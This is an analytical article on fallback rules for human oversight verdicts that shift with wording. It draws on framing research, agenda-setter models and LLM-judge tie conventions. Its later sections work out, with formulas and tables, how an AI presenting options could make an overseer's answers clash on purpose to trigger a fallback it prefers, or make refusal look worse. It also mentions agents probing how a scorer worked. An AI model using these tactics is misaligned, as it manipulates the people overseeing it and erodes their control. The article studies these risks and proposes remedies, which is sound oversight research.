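# Fallback rules for frame-inconsistent oversight verdicts, and how an AI could exploit them

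## What is a frame-inconsistent verdict, and why does it need a fallback rule?

A frame-inconsistent verdict is a set of answers in which one overseer, asked the same question in several equivalent wordings, favours different outcomes depending on the wording. The problem arises in human oversight of AI systems, where a person approves, corrects or stops what a system does, often based on a description the system wrote. Because wording is known to shift people's choices, a careful organisation may ask the question in several ways and compare the answers. If they disagree, the organisation has no verdict it can rely on and needs a fallback rule to decide what happens. No published work appears to focus on such rules. Psychology and economics have well-tested results about the inconsistency, but most claims about how an AI system could exploit a fallback rule are inferences from those results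 and from neighbouring fields.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, uses the worked example of a hospital AI tool that finds bleeding in head scans, with a senior radiologist auditing its output. Suppose the tool proposes a new setting for itself (the numbers here are invented). In one wording, the radiologist reads that the new setting halves the false alarms and finds 95 of every 100 haemorrhages, where the present one finds 97, and she approves it. In another wording, she reads that the new setting halves the false alarms and misses 5 of every 100 haemorrhages, where the present one misses 3, and she refuses it. Both wordings describe the same two settings, but the rise from 3 misses to 5, an increase of two-thirds, looks much larger than the fall from 97 detections to 95.

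### How wording changes a choice

Psychologists call this a framing effect. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) gives the standard demonstration. Students were asked to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. Of 152 students, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. They chose between 400 people dying for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would, and 22% chose the certain option.

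The explanation that Tversky and Kahneman give is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life gained or lost counts for less than the one before. The "saved" wording puts the reference point at 600 deaths. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, and the sure option wins. The "die" wording puts the reference point at no deaths, so 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, and the gamble wins. (Their full theory also reweights the probabilities.)

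Each student saw only one version of the disease problem, so the results cannot show that any individual was inconsistent. But if the two groups were alike, 72% of people would take the sure option in one wording and 78% would take the gamble in the other, so at least half would switch options with the wording. To test individuals directly, Tversky and Kahneman gave 205 people several choices between gambles, two of which were the same choice in different words. In one description, a player had a 25% chance of reaching a second stage and had to choose beforehand between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45 at that stage. The other description combined the probabilities, offering a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45. By the counts they print, 101 of the 205 gave matching answers.

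The radiologist may have no underlying preference for either wording to distort. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people often form a preference while they answer, out of whatever considerations the question brings forward, at least when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. His main evidence concerns the method of questioning more than the wording. In an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, people chose between a likely modest win and an unlikely large one, and also set a selling price for each. Of those who chose the likely win, 87% put a higher price on the unlikely one.

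Such reversals are hard to eliminate, but Slovic cites two studies that did so in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A radiologist who rules on a new setting once a year has none of these, and most oversight of consequential AI decisions probably lacks them too. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to AI systems in general. It treats human preferences as partly built by interaction and recommends that developers measure how interface design and questioning change them. If the radiologist had no preference about the setting before she was asked, no fallback rule can recover a true verdict from her two answers, and the rule itself partly determines the result.

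### Definitions and notation

The *overseer* is the person or group whose verdict is supposed to determine which option is chosen. The *presenter* is whoever describes the options to the overseer, here usually an AI system. A *frame* is one of several descriptions of the same options and outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman use "decision frame" for the decision-maker's own conception of the problem, which the wording only partly controls. A *multiple-framing check* means asking the same question in several frames and comparing the answers.

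Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, supply a convenient notation. In their model, a choice depends on a set A of alternatives and also on a frame f, and they write the chosen alternative as c(A, f). With A fixed, a verdict can be written simply as v(f), the outcome that the overseer favours in frame f. Literal answers need translating first. "Yes" to "Shall we adopt the new setting?" and "no" to "Shall we keep the present one?" name the same outcome, whereas two yeses would clash. After translation, the procedure for frames f₁ to fₙ is:

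- if v(f₁) = v(f₂) = … = v(fₙ), the verdict is consistent and that outcome takes effect;
- otherwise, the outcome is F(v(f₁), …, v(fₙ)), where F is the fallback rule.

In the hospital example, v(found) = new setting and v(missed) = present setting. These verdicts differ, so the fallback rule F applies. The *fallback outcome* is the state of the world that F produces in a given case. It may be one that the overseer did not favour in any frame.

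Salant and Rubinstein also study a ranking that places one alternative above another only if the person chooses it in every frame. That ranking places neither of the hospital's settings above the other. Since the overseer's answers don't rank the two settings, F decides between them on a basis other than those answers.

All of this depends on the frames being equivalent, which is a stricter condition than it looks. Salant and Rubinstein count as a frame only information that has no bearing on a rational assessment of the alternatives. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, point out that two statements can be logically equivalent while a speaker's choice between them is informative. Let C be some fact that matters to the decision, and suppose that a speaker uses wording "A" more often when C holds than when it does not:

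P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

With only two wordings available, Bayes' rule then gives

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

so a listener who hears "A" has reason to think C more likely than one who hears "B". If people tend to talk about misses when misses have gone up, the radiologist who reads about misses has a sensible reason for caution that the arithmetic does not contain. Sher and McKenzie find strong evidence of such leakage for descriptions of a single proportion, such as survival and mortality rates, which is the kind of description in the hospital case. For gambles like those in the disease problem, they regard its role as less clear. One remedy, which is an inference from their argument, is to put the same fixed set of frames to the overseer every time and to tell her so. Nobody has then picked the wording for this case, and it carries no news.

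### Noise, disagreement and changes of mind

Two clashing answers can have other causes than the frame, and each calls for a different response.

Random noise shows up when the *same* wording draws different answers on different days. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for it in the ratings that developers use to train language models on human feedback. One rater scored the same exchange, a greeting and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers tested for framing separately, by comparing the harm ratings that one person gave to two requests the researchers judged equivalent. In 16.7% of 281 such comparisons, the ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor. The researchers found the pairs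 with a software measure of similarity and then read them for content, so a few of these gaps may reflect real differences in meaning.

In practice, frame inconsistency differs from noise because noise averages out. Wu (2026) argues in *Aligning to Illusions* that aggregating training data can deal with random errors, but not with the structured errors that arise when the questioning shapes people's preferences. Of Tversky and Kahneman's 205 respondents, 83 moved towards the riskier prospect when the probabilities were multiplied out, and 21 moved the other way. If these mismatches had been slips, equally likely in either description of the gamble, the two numbers should have been about equal. Handing the question to a machine doesn't guarantee stability either, since *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) found that the probabilities returned by one AI decision model respond strongly to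 gain and loss wording.

Asking about each frame only once cannot separate noise from framing effects, and noise alone often triggers the check. Suppose an overseer picks the same outcome with probability p in every frame, independently each time. The chance that n answers are not all the same is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.9, this is 18% with two frames and about 41% with five. Adding frames makes the check more sensitive but also produces more disagreements from noise. The hospital could show the radiologist each wording twice, some days apart. If she approves the "found" text both times and refuses the "missed" text both times, the wording is the more likely cause. If her answers vary for each text, she is unsure.

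Disagreement between people is another matter again. One radiologist may approve the new setting in both wordings while a colleague refuses it in both. Each is perfectly consistent, and the hospital needs a way of combining opinions, such as a vote. The two problems blur if the hospital shows each reviewer only one wording, because a clash could then come from the reviewers or from the frames. Ghafouri and colleagues add that people may read a criterion such as "helpful" differently and apply their own reading with complete regularity, which no test of self-consistency will reveal. (When the overseer is a group, v(f) stands for the group's decision in frame f, however it reaches that decision.)

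Finally, the radiologist may learn something between the two questions, for instance that the tool missed two bleeds last week. Changing her answer because of new information isn't inconsistent, and her later answer should normally stand. A multiple-framing check therefore has to vary the wording while keeping her information the same, which gets harder the longer the check takes.

### Why the check is incomplete without a fallback rule

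When an overseer's answers clash, showing her both is sometimes enough to resolve the conflict. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 73% of respondents made two separate choices that together gave a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Hardly anyone picked the pair of options that gave a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether you win or lose. Presenting the combined gambles side by side exposed the mistake, and all 86 people in a new group chose the better one, so no fallback rule was needed.

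The disease problem has no such resolution, and neither does the hospital's. The radiologist cannot work out from comparing "95 found" with "5 missed" how many missed bleeds to accept in exchange for halving false alarms. Tversky and Kahneman remark that the theory of rational choice requires people to resolve their inconsistencies but "offers no guidance on how to do so." The hospital also cannot count on her to notice the inconsistency unaided. Wu had 50 participants choose between pairs of AI responses and then, in 200 trials, secretly showed them the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to detect 91% of the swaps. That task differs from answering one question in two wordings, but the result is a good reason to compare written records of the answers.

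Meanwhile, scans keep arriving, and the tool has to run on some setting while it reads them. If the hospital has no rule for clashing answers, the present setting stays in force, which has the same effect as refusing the update. If someone had scheduled the update to install at midnight unless a radiologist objected, the lack of a verdict would have brought in the new setting. Whoever arranged the default chose the outcome, perhaps without thinking of it as a choice. Gaube and colleagues list doing nothing among the decisions open to an overseer and count harm from inaction among the risks to weigh. They ask at the outset what should happen when effective oversight is infeasible, but their framework leaves the question largely open.

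Discarding unreliable answers is itself a fallback rule, and it can push the results in one direction. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority classification changed for 18.6% of the requests, because those raters had on average judged the requests less harmful.

An organisation that runs a multiple-framing check therefore has a fallback rule whether or not it has written one down, and a presenter that knows the rule may have reasons to want a clash. The rules in use or under discussion fall into four families:

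- **Inaction:** the overseer's organisation does nothing new, so the hospital keeps the present setting.
- **Postponement:** the question stays open, and the radiologist decides or answers it again later.
- **Escalation:** the case passes to another, usually scarcer, reviewer, such as the hospital's one clinical safety officer (machine-learning papers call this deferral).
- **Supermajority:** a verdict counts only if more than a simple majority of frames or judges support it, for example four wordings out of five.

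## How does a known fallback give power to whoever presents the options?

A fallback rule can give the presenter two kinds of power. The first is a threat. If the fallback outcome is bad for the overseer, she may accept a poor proposal to avoid it, so the threat works best when the fallback never happens. The second is a trigger. If the fallback outcome suits the presenter, the presenter can gain by causing the inconsistency that brings it about, but only if the fallback then happens. Political economists have modelled the threat since the 1970s and tested it on school budgets. The trigger is an inference that follows from simple arithmetic under certain assumptions about the presenter.

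### The threat: a bad fallback makes a poor proposal acceptable

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, model an official, the agenda setter, who proposes a public budget to voters. The agenda setter corresponds to the presenter. The voters can only accept or refuse the proposal, and if they refuse, a fallback budget takes effect. The law fixes this fallback, and the setter cannot change it. Romer and Rosenthal assume that nobody else can make a proposal, that there is one vote in which everybody takes part, and that the setter knows the voters' preferences and wants the largest budget that will pass. Each voter has an ideal budget and likes a budget less the further it is above or below that ideal.

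Take a single voter whose ideal is 100 and who minds an excess exactly as much as an equal shortfall (the numbers are invented). If the fallback is r, somewhere below 100, refusing costs her 100 − r. She therefore accepts a proposal E as long as

E − 100 ≤ 100 − r, which is the same as E ≤ 200 − r.

The setter proposes 200 − r. That leaves her indifferent, and the model counts an indifferent voter as a yes.

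| Fallback budget | Voter's loss if she refuses | Budget the setter obtains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 40 | 60 | 160 |
| 80 | 20 | 120 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

Romer and Rosenthal prove a more general result, for many voters and without assuming symmetry. As long as the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it never reduces the budget the setter can pass, and may raise it, because a lower fallback can only add votes. A voter who prefers 120 to 80 must have an ideal above 80, so she likes 40 even less than 80 and will also prefer 120 to 40.

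They illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can get voters to spend on the new one, even though the old bridge's condition doesn't affect how large the replacement should be. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters will approve a plan even though every one of them would have preferred a smaller one.

The setter's power depends on being the only one who can make proposals. If a rival could put 100 on the ballot, the voter would choose it over 160 whatever the fallback was. An AI system that writes all the options an overseer sees has a similar monopoly, though an organisation can take it away by letting others add options. Even where a proposal needs a majority, as in a legislature, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) describes it as unclear how far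 voting restrains one person who controls what comes to a vote.

A fallback that sounds strict can therefore weaken control. When Romer and Rosenthal wrote, the US Congress was considering "zero-base" reviews, which would require programmes to justify their budgets from nothing at least every five years. They warned that a fallback of zero might strengthen agencies whose programmes most people wanted to keep, particularly if the volume of reviews swamped the committees and made them lax. The same reasoning applies to a hospital that switches off its scan-reading tool whenever the radiologist's answers clash. If scans then wait unread overnight, she has a reason to approve a setting she would otherwise refuse, and to approve it however the question is worded.

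A multiple-framing check does put some limit on the threat. Suppose that the voter's ideal is 100 in one frame and 90 in another, and that the fallback is 40. She would accept up to 160 in the one and up to 140 in the other, so only a proposal of 140 or less gets a consistent yes. The setter has to satisfy her in her least generous frame. (This is an extension of Romer and Rosenthal's model, and it assumes that she answers each question sincerely instead of aiming for consistency.)

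### Oregon's school budgets

Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the model in Oregon, where voters had to approve most school budgets. A district could spend a certain amount without a vote, and that amount grew by 6% a year from a base tied to its spending in 1916. If voters rejected a larger budget, the district fell back on that amount. The fallback varied widely across districts for reasons that had little to do with current needs, and in many it was zero.

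The threat was credible because schools in some districts did close for several months after voters refused. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) reports from earlier work on these elections that the setter's leverage was particularly strong where the fallback was too small to keep the schools open. In the paper's model, the exact amount below that threshold doesn't matter, because the schools close either way.

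The elections also departed from the simple model because officials could make another proposal after voters refused one. Of 111 districts studied by Ladha and colleagues in 1971, 69 passed a budget at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. In May 1984, according to Education Week's *Grades Are Skewed* (1984), voters approved only 15 of 105 levies. A state official said that residents tended to refuse the first time, which forced districts to trim their budgets for the next ballot. Repeated votes weaken the threat of the fallback because a voter who expects a second, smaller proposal has less to fear from refusing.

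Ladha and colleagues also found evidence that voters underestimated the state aid their schools received. Since that aid was part of the fallback, refusing looked worse than it was, and officials benefited. The threat thus depends on how the overseer perceives the fallback. An AI that describes both the fallback and its own proposal could gain in the same way by making the fallback look worse, though this is an inference from the school case.

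In 1987, Oregon's voters approved a "safety net" for school districts that lost their levy votes. It mattered a good deal to the roughly one-third of districts (100 of 303, according to Education Week, 1989) that had no up-to-date tax base and so had to put a levy request on the ballot every year. From 1987 to 1990, a district that lost could fall back on at least the previous year's spending, unadjusted for inflation. *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) used this change to retest the agenda-setter model, comparing levy elections under the safety net with those before 1987, when the fallback was often zero or very low.

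As the model predicts, Corcoran and colleagues found that the safety net, by improving what voters got if they refused, sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat to win approval for relatively large budgets. This change over time is better evidence than a comparison between districts with high and low fallbacks, because such districts may differ in many other ways. However, other things may also have changed in the same years.

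Officials elsewhere have also adjusted their proposals to the rules. Grosz and Milton found that when the voting rules for local school funding were loosened, officials proposed larger taxes. These proposals won less support from voters but doubled approved spending.

### The trigger: when the presenter prefers the fallback

In the model, a guaranteed fallback can also remove the setter's reason to propose anything. Suppose a district used a fallback of 40 to win a budget of 160, which then became its guaranteed fallback. A voter with an ideal of 100 would now accept anything between 40 and 160, but the setter has no reason to propose less than 160, because a refusal leaves the budget there. Romer and Rosenthal briefly note that once the fallback is at or above the median voter's ideal, the setter can do no better than keep it. A school official could do that by making no proposal. An AI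 system that has to submit a proposal may not have this option, but if conflicting answers also trigger the fallback, it could get the same outcome by causing a conflict.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on a few quantities. Let q be the probability that the overseer's answers clash. Let b be the value to the presenter of the fallback outcome, and m the average value to the presenter of a consistent verdict, counting approvals and refusals in proportion to how often they occur. The presenter's expected payoff is

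q·b + (1 − q)·m.

Now suppose that the presenter can raise the probability of a clash from q₀ to q₁ at a cost c. Subtracting the old payoff from the new one shows that this pays if

(q₁ − q₀)(b − m) > c.

Suppose, with invented values, that the hospital's scan-reading tool acts as if full approval of the new setting is worth 10, a limited trial 4 and refusal 0, and that a clash leads to the trial. If 30% of the radiologist's consistent verdicts are approvals, then m = 3. Raising the chance of a clash from 10% to 50% gains 0.4 × (4 − 3) = 0.4, which is worthwhile if the tool loses less than that in the process. If 70% of her consistent verdicts are approvals, then m = 7 and the same step loses 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The tool would then do better by making clashes rarer, either by describing the options clearly or by slanting every description the same way.

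The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The presenter cares only about its expected payoff, so risk makes no difference.
- The value of the fallback outcome stays the same however often the presenter brings it about.
- The case stands alone. In a long series, the hospital might notice the rise in clashes and change the rule or stop trusting the tool.
- The cost c covers everything the presenter loses by the attempt, including the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty.
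- The average value of a consistent verdict, m, stays fixed as the probability of a clash rises.

The assumption about m is the most doubtful. It holds if the extra clashes replace approvals and refusals in proportion, but a presenter that can predict the overseer's answers would want to replace only the refusals. If m changes from m₀ to m₁, the condition becomes

(q₁ − q₀)(b − m₀) + (1 − q₁)(m₁ − m₀) > c.

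If the radiologist approves 30% of the time and the tool causes clashes only in cases she would have refused, each clash replaces a value of 0 with a value of 4. Raising the clash rate from 10% to 50% then gains 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, four times as much as before. Selective clashes can produce a gain even when she approves 70% of the time and indiscriminate ones would produce a loss. The incentive depends on the verdict that each clash replaces, so comparing the fallback with the average verdict can understate it.

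Ordinary noise makes it harder to detect a presenter's attempt to trigger the fallback. An overseer who picks the same outcome 90% of the time in each frame gives conflicting answers to two frames in 18% of cases even if the presenter does nothing to cause them, so a single conflict is weak evidence of manipulation.

The threat is stronger the more the overseer dislikes the fallback, while the presenter has more reason to trigger the fallback the more it likes the result, so a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. In the budget example, raising the fallback from 40 to 120 removes the threat, since no budget above 120 can pass, but it also gives the setter a fallback worth triggering. Some fallbacks create both problems. If the new setting takes effect automatically whenever the radiologist's answers clash, and she thinks it dangerous, she may approve a milder version to avoid it, while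 the tool gains from any clash she fails to prevent.

### A working example: ties between AI answers

Automated comparison of AI answers already uses a fallback rule of this kind. Developers often rank AI systems by having a language model read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, but its choice can depend on which answer comes first. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by showing three models pairs of very similar answers in both orders. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 gave consistent results in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%.

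Their remedy was to run each comparison in both orders and declare a win only if the same answer won both times. If the winner changed with the order, they recorded a tie. The two orders are frames, the judge is the overseer, and the tie is the fallback. The system that wrote an answer has an interest similar to a presenter's in what happens when the judge's verdicts conflict, although it supplies one of the options instead of describing them all.

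A common way of scoring gives each side half a point for a tie. Suppose that a contestant wins a fraction p of the consistent verdicts. Then b = ½ and m = p, and extra clashes pay if

(q₁ − q₀)(½ − p) > c.

This can hold only if p is below one half, so the weaker contestant gains from ties and the stronger one loses. With p = 0.2, a rise in clashes from 20% to 50% of comparisons raises the weaker contestant's score from 26% to 35% and lowers the stronger one's from 74% to 65%. The gain follows from the scoring and is not evidence that any system has written its answers to produce ties. The contestant also doesn't control the order in which the judge reads the answers, so it could raise the clash rate only through its own text.

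Recording a tie makes sense when nobody is trying to exploit the rule. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared the verdicts of four judges with a benchmark's reference answers. The verdict from the original order matched the reference on 60–69% of pairs where swapping the order made no difference, but on only 47–51% of pairs where swapping changed the winner, about as often as a coin toss would. Half a point each is a reasonable summary of such a comparison, unless a contestant can make the judge inconsistent in comparisons that the contestant would otherwise have lost.

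*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) distinguishes ties where people favour neither answer, which a well-calibrated judge should return, from ties that discard a real difference because people agree on which answer is better. The weaker contestant gains from the second kind. Natural ties, at least in human voting, are more common between closely matched contestants. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous AI answers, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of systems, rising to 21.1% among closely matched pairs. The weaker contestant in a close pair has little to gain from more ties, because p is already near one half. In a lopsided pair it has much more to gain, but it would probably find a clash harder to bring about.

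The convention is still in use in 2026. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) applied it to 4,000 comparisons with five recent judges, counting each tie as half a win. The judges were consistent across the two orders in 78.5–89.4% of comparisons, and 11.6–22.1% ended as ties, including some that the judge itself had declared. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) also records a win only when both orders agree, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, recommends marking disagreements as ties.

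Other researchers handle clashes differently, which changes what a contestant could gain:

- *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports verdicts that depend on the order but leaves them out of the overall result. The contestant no longer collects half a point, though it would still gain if the clashes fell mainly on comparisons that it was going to lose.
- *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) averages graded scores from the two orders, on a scale from −2 to 2. A strong preference in one order can then outweigh a slight preference in the other, so a clash need not end in a tie.
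- *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) showed the answers in a fixed order in its later comparisons. With only one frame there is no clash to exploit, but any bias towards a position goes straight into the results.

These papers show that developers have no single standard, though not how common each practice is. The choice of fallback rule matters because some judges still give inconsistent verdicts so often that the rule settles a large share of their comparisons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers and found inconsistency rates between 25.3% and 76.2%. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) found that when models judged edited images, swapping the order reversed up to 60.9% of decisions. Repeating a question unchanged reversed only 1.0–10.5%, so noise explains little of the worst case.

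### The premises of the exploitation argument

The claim that an AI presenter would exploit a fallback rule has three premises:

1. The presenter knows the rule, or behaves as if it did.
2. The presenter's behaviour favours some outcomes over others, and it favours the fallback over the verdicts that clashes would replace.
3. The presenter can make clashes more likely, at a cost smaller than the gain.

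If all three premises hold and the presenter acts on its incentives, it follows arithmetically from the trigger condition that the presenter will induce inconsistent verdicts. Whether each premise holds is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between systems.

The premise that the presenter knows the rule is the easiest to satisfy, since organisations often publish their procedures and a system that submits many proposals can observe what happens to them. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents in a security evaluation had tried to find out how the scorer worked. A presenter may not even need to represent the rule explicitly. If developers train a system on the outcomes of its proposals, and ambiguous descriptions lead to outcomes that score well, training could favour ambiguity even if the system never plans to be ambiguous.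 Huang and colleagues raise a similar concern about using AI judges to train other models, because optimisation can amplify any shortcuts a judge leaves open.

The presenter's preferences are harder to establish. Romer and Rosenthal assume that officials want larger budgets, and add that a school superintendent may sincerely believe the spending is good for the community. An AI presenter doesn't need bad intent either. A scan-reading tool trained to reduce false alarms might favour a trial of the new setting because the trial reduces them. But some systems may have no stable preference about a particular decision, and others may prefer an honest refusal to a trial obtained through confusion. An organisation can't tell from the fallback rule alone which kind of system it has.

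Control over consistency depends partly on who writes the frames. An AI system that writes every description has many ways to influence whether the answers agree. The tool has fewer if the hospital fixes the wordings and the tool only fills in the figures, although it may still choose which settings to propose and how closely matched they are. The Oregon evidence helps little here, because school officials gained by making refusal unattractive and didn't need to confuse anyone. Ladha and colleagues also found no sign that those officials learned from failed votes how to adjust their next proposal. A presenter with an incentive to induce inconsistency may likewise lack the skill to do it, and experiments are needed to find out how well it can.

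## Can a presenter make a verdict inconsistent on purpose?

A presenter can probably make a verdict inconsistent on purpose in some cases, but no study appears to have measured this directly. Experiments show that wording changes the answers of both AI systems and people, and that a single misleading sentence can overturn an AI judge's correct verdict. None of these experiments tested a presenter that tried to make a human overseer contradict herself in order to trigger a fallback it preferred. The argument that a presenter could do this starts from an asymmetry between winning a verdict and making one inconsistent.

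### Steering and spoiling

*Steering* means getting the overseer to give the presenter's preferred answer in every frame, so that the verdict passes the multiple-framing check. *Spoiling* means making her answers differ, so that the fallback rule applies. Suppose that the radiologist would refuse the new setting in both wordings. To steer her, the scan-reading tool has to change both answers. To spoil the verdict, it has to change only one. (A rule that tolerates a dissenting frame raises that number.)

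The size of this advantage depends on how many frames there are and how strong the tool's influence is. Suppose that the tool can turn a refusal into an approval with probability s in each of n frames, independently. Then

P(steered) = sⁿ

P(spoiled) = 1 − sⁿ − (1 − s)ⁿ

| Chance of changing each answer (s) | Steered, 2 frames | Spoiled, 2 frames | Steered, 5 frames | Spoiled, 5 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
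| 10% | 1% | 18% | under 0.1% | 41% |
| 30% | 9% | 42% | 0.2% | 83% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 3% | 94% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 59% | 41% |

With two frames, steering is more likely than a clash only if s is above two-thirds. With five frames, s has to be above about 87%. Adding frames therefore protects the hospital against a false approval but makes it easier for a weak presenter to cause a clash.

The independence assumption matters a great deal. If the tool changes the radiologist's opinion of the setting itself, her answers will tend to change together. In the extreme case where they all change or none do, steering succeeds with probability s and spoiling never happens, because spoiling requires influence that works in one wording and not in another.

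Voting theory has a related asymmetry. Researchers study how someone could change an election's structure, for instance by adding or removing candidates, either to make one candidate win or to stop one from winning. *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (2012) reports that stopping a candidate is never computationally harder than making one win, up to a polynomial factor, and that it was much easier in simulated elections. ("Fallback" here is the name of a voting system.) But *Anyone but Him* shows that in some elections a given kind of change can make a candidate win but can't stop one from winning. For example, if a candidate must beat every rival head to head to win, removing a rival can create a winner where there was none, but it can't unseat an existing winner. The parallel is also loose, because stopping one candidate usually lets another win, whereas a spoiled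 verdict has no winner. Whether a verdict is easier to spoil than to steer therefore has to be checked for each procedure.

### Why not simply win?

A very persuasive presenter, or one whose influence carries over from frame to frame, could simply win the verdict instead of making it inconsistent. A presenter also has no reason to make a verdict inconsistent if the fallback is worth no more to it than a refusal.

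Between those cases, the objection fails because an attempt to win that succeeds in only some frames still spoils the verdict. Take the earlier invented payoffs of 10 for approval, 4 for the trial that follows a clash and 0 for refusal. With two frames and s = 30%, a tool that tries to win approval in both gets an average of 0.09 × 10 = 0.9 from approvals and 0.42 × 4 = 1.68 from clashes. Nearly two-thirds of its expected gain comes from attempts that won approval in only one frame.

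### AI advisers and gain-loss wording

The most detailed recent evidence on how framing produces clashes comes from AI systems that give advice. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in healthcare, finance, careers and law. They presented each scenario at four probabilities of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), in three wordings each. The gain wording gave the chance of success, the loss wording gave the chance of not succeeding, and a neutral wording gave the chance of success in plainer terms. They gave the resulting 2,880 prompts to seven language models, which had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and never saw two wordings of a scenario together.

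The answer changed between the gain and loss wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 complete groups, or 32.41%. A group is one scenario at one probability, put to one model. Only 42 groups, or 0.63%, switched between "yes" and "no". The other 98.1% of the changes involved "uncertain". The most common change, in 1,301 groups, was from "uncertain" when the model read about the chance of success to "no" when it read about the chance of failure. In another 681, "yes" became "uncertain". The rate of change ranged from 21.58% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.33% for GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model.

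Noise explains only a little of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, the answer changed in 34.32% of comparisons when the wording changed, and in 7.12% when the same wording was repeated. Three human raters who didn't know which wording a model had received also judged the advice given under the loss wording to be more directive and to present more risk. So if an overseer relies on an AI adviser, the wording of the description the adviser receives could affect her verdict even if she never reads it.

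For a fallback rule, the movement into and out of "uncertain" matters more than the rare reversals, because somebody has to decide whether "uncertain" clashes with a firm answer. The same data give very different results under different conventions:

- If any difference counts as a clash, the fallback applies in 32.41% of groups.
- If "uncertain" counts as a refusal, only changes to or from "yes" matter. By arithmetic from the published counts, between 11% and 13% of groups then clash.
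- If only a "yes" against a "no" counts, the figure is 0.63%.

The first convention makes spoiling easy, because a presenter only has to get the overseer to answer "uncertain" in one frame. The last makes spoiling hard but steering easier. If "uncertain" is compatible with "yes", a presenter that wants approval needs a "yes" in only one frame and "uncertain" in the rest. Under the middle convention, an "uncertain" can still break an approval but not a refusal. An organisation also needs a rule for when every answer is "uncertain", because those answers are consistent but don't decide the question.

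Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy, which was to state the chances of both success and failure in a standard form. On 32 held-out scenarios, this cut the rate of changed answers from 34.20% to 6.68%, about the level of ordinary noise. Telling the model to look past the framing reduced it only to 22.83%. When both probabilities are stated, a presenter can't cause a clash by choosing which one to mention. The researchers point out that the remedy doesn't make the advice correct, and they didn't test it on human decision-makers.

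Forcing a choice between two options produces more outright reversals. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave language models two options in moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas, then rewrote each dilemma to favour the option the model had rejected. On average, 28.6% of decisions flipped. In the three small models they examined most closely, stressing different values had the largest effect, flipping 36.3–47.2% of decisions, compared with 18.0–21.5% for plain paraphrases. More vivid language flipped no more decisions than a paraphrase did. Some of these rewrites may not be equivalent frames, since calling the same post "unsafe for people" in one version and "a contested idea" in another arguably adds an opinion. An AI that writes its own descriptions could add opinions in the same way.

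### AI judges

A judge can become less sensitive to one kind of reframing while becoming more sensitive to another. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small language model on moral dilemmas taken from classic novels. The model wrote competing arguments, judged them in pairs, and learned to write the kind that won. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of highly ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. But on a separate set of everyday advice questions, it accepted the user's framing of the problem in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables also fell, from 56.5% to 53.4%.

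A check that only reversed the options would have rated the trained model as more reliable and missed the influence that had grown. A presenter that knows which frames a check uses could steer the verdict through kinds of influence that the check doesn't vary, without causing any clash. Organisations should therefore be cautious about treating a low clash rate as proof of sound judgement.

Optimising a system can also change how often the fallback applies without anyone intending it. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues scored order-dependent verdicts as ties. When they tested the model after training as a judge of arguments written by people, it left 47.3% of pairs unresolved, up from 33.5%. This isn't evidence that the model learned to exploit ties, since it hadn't written those arguments.

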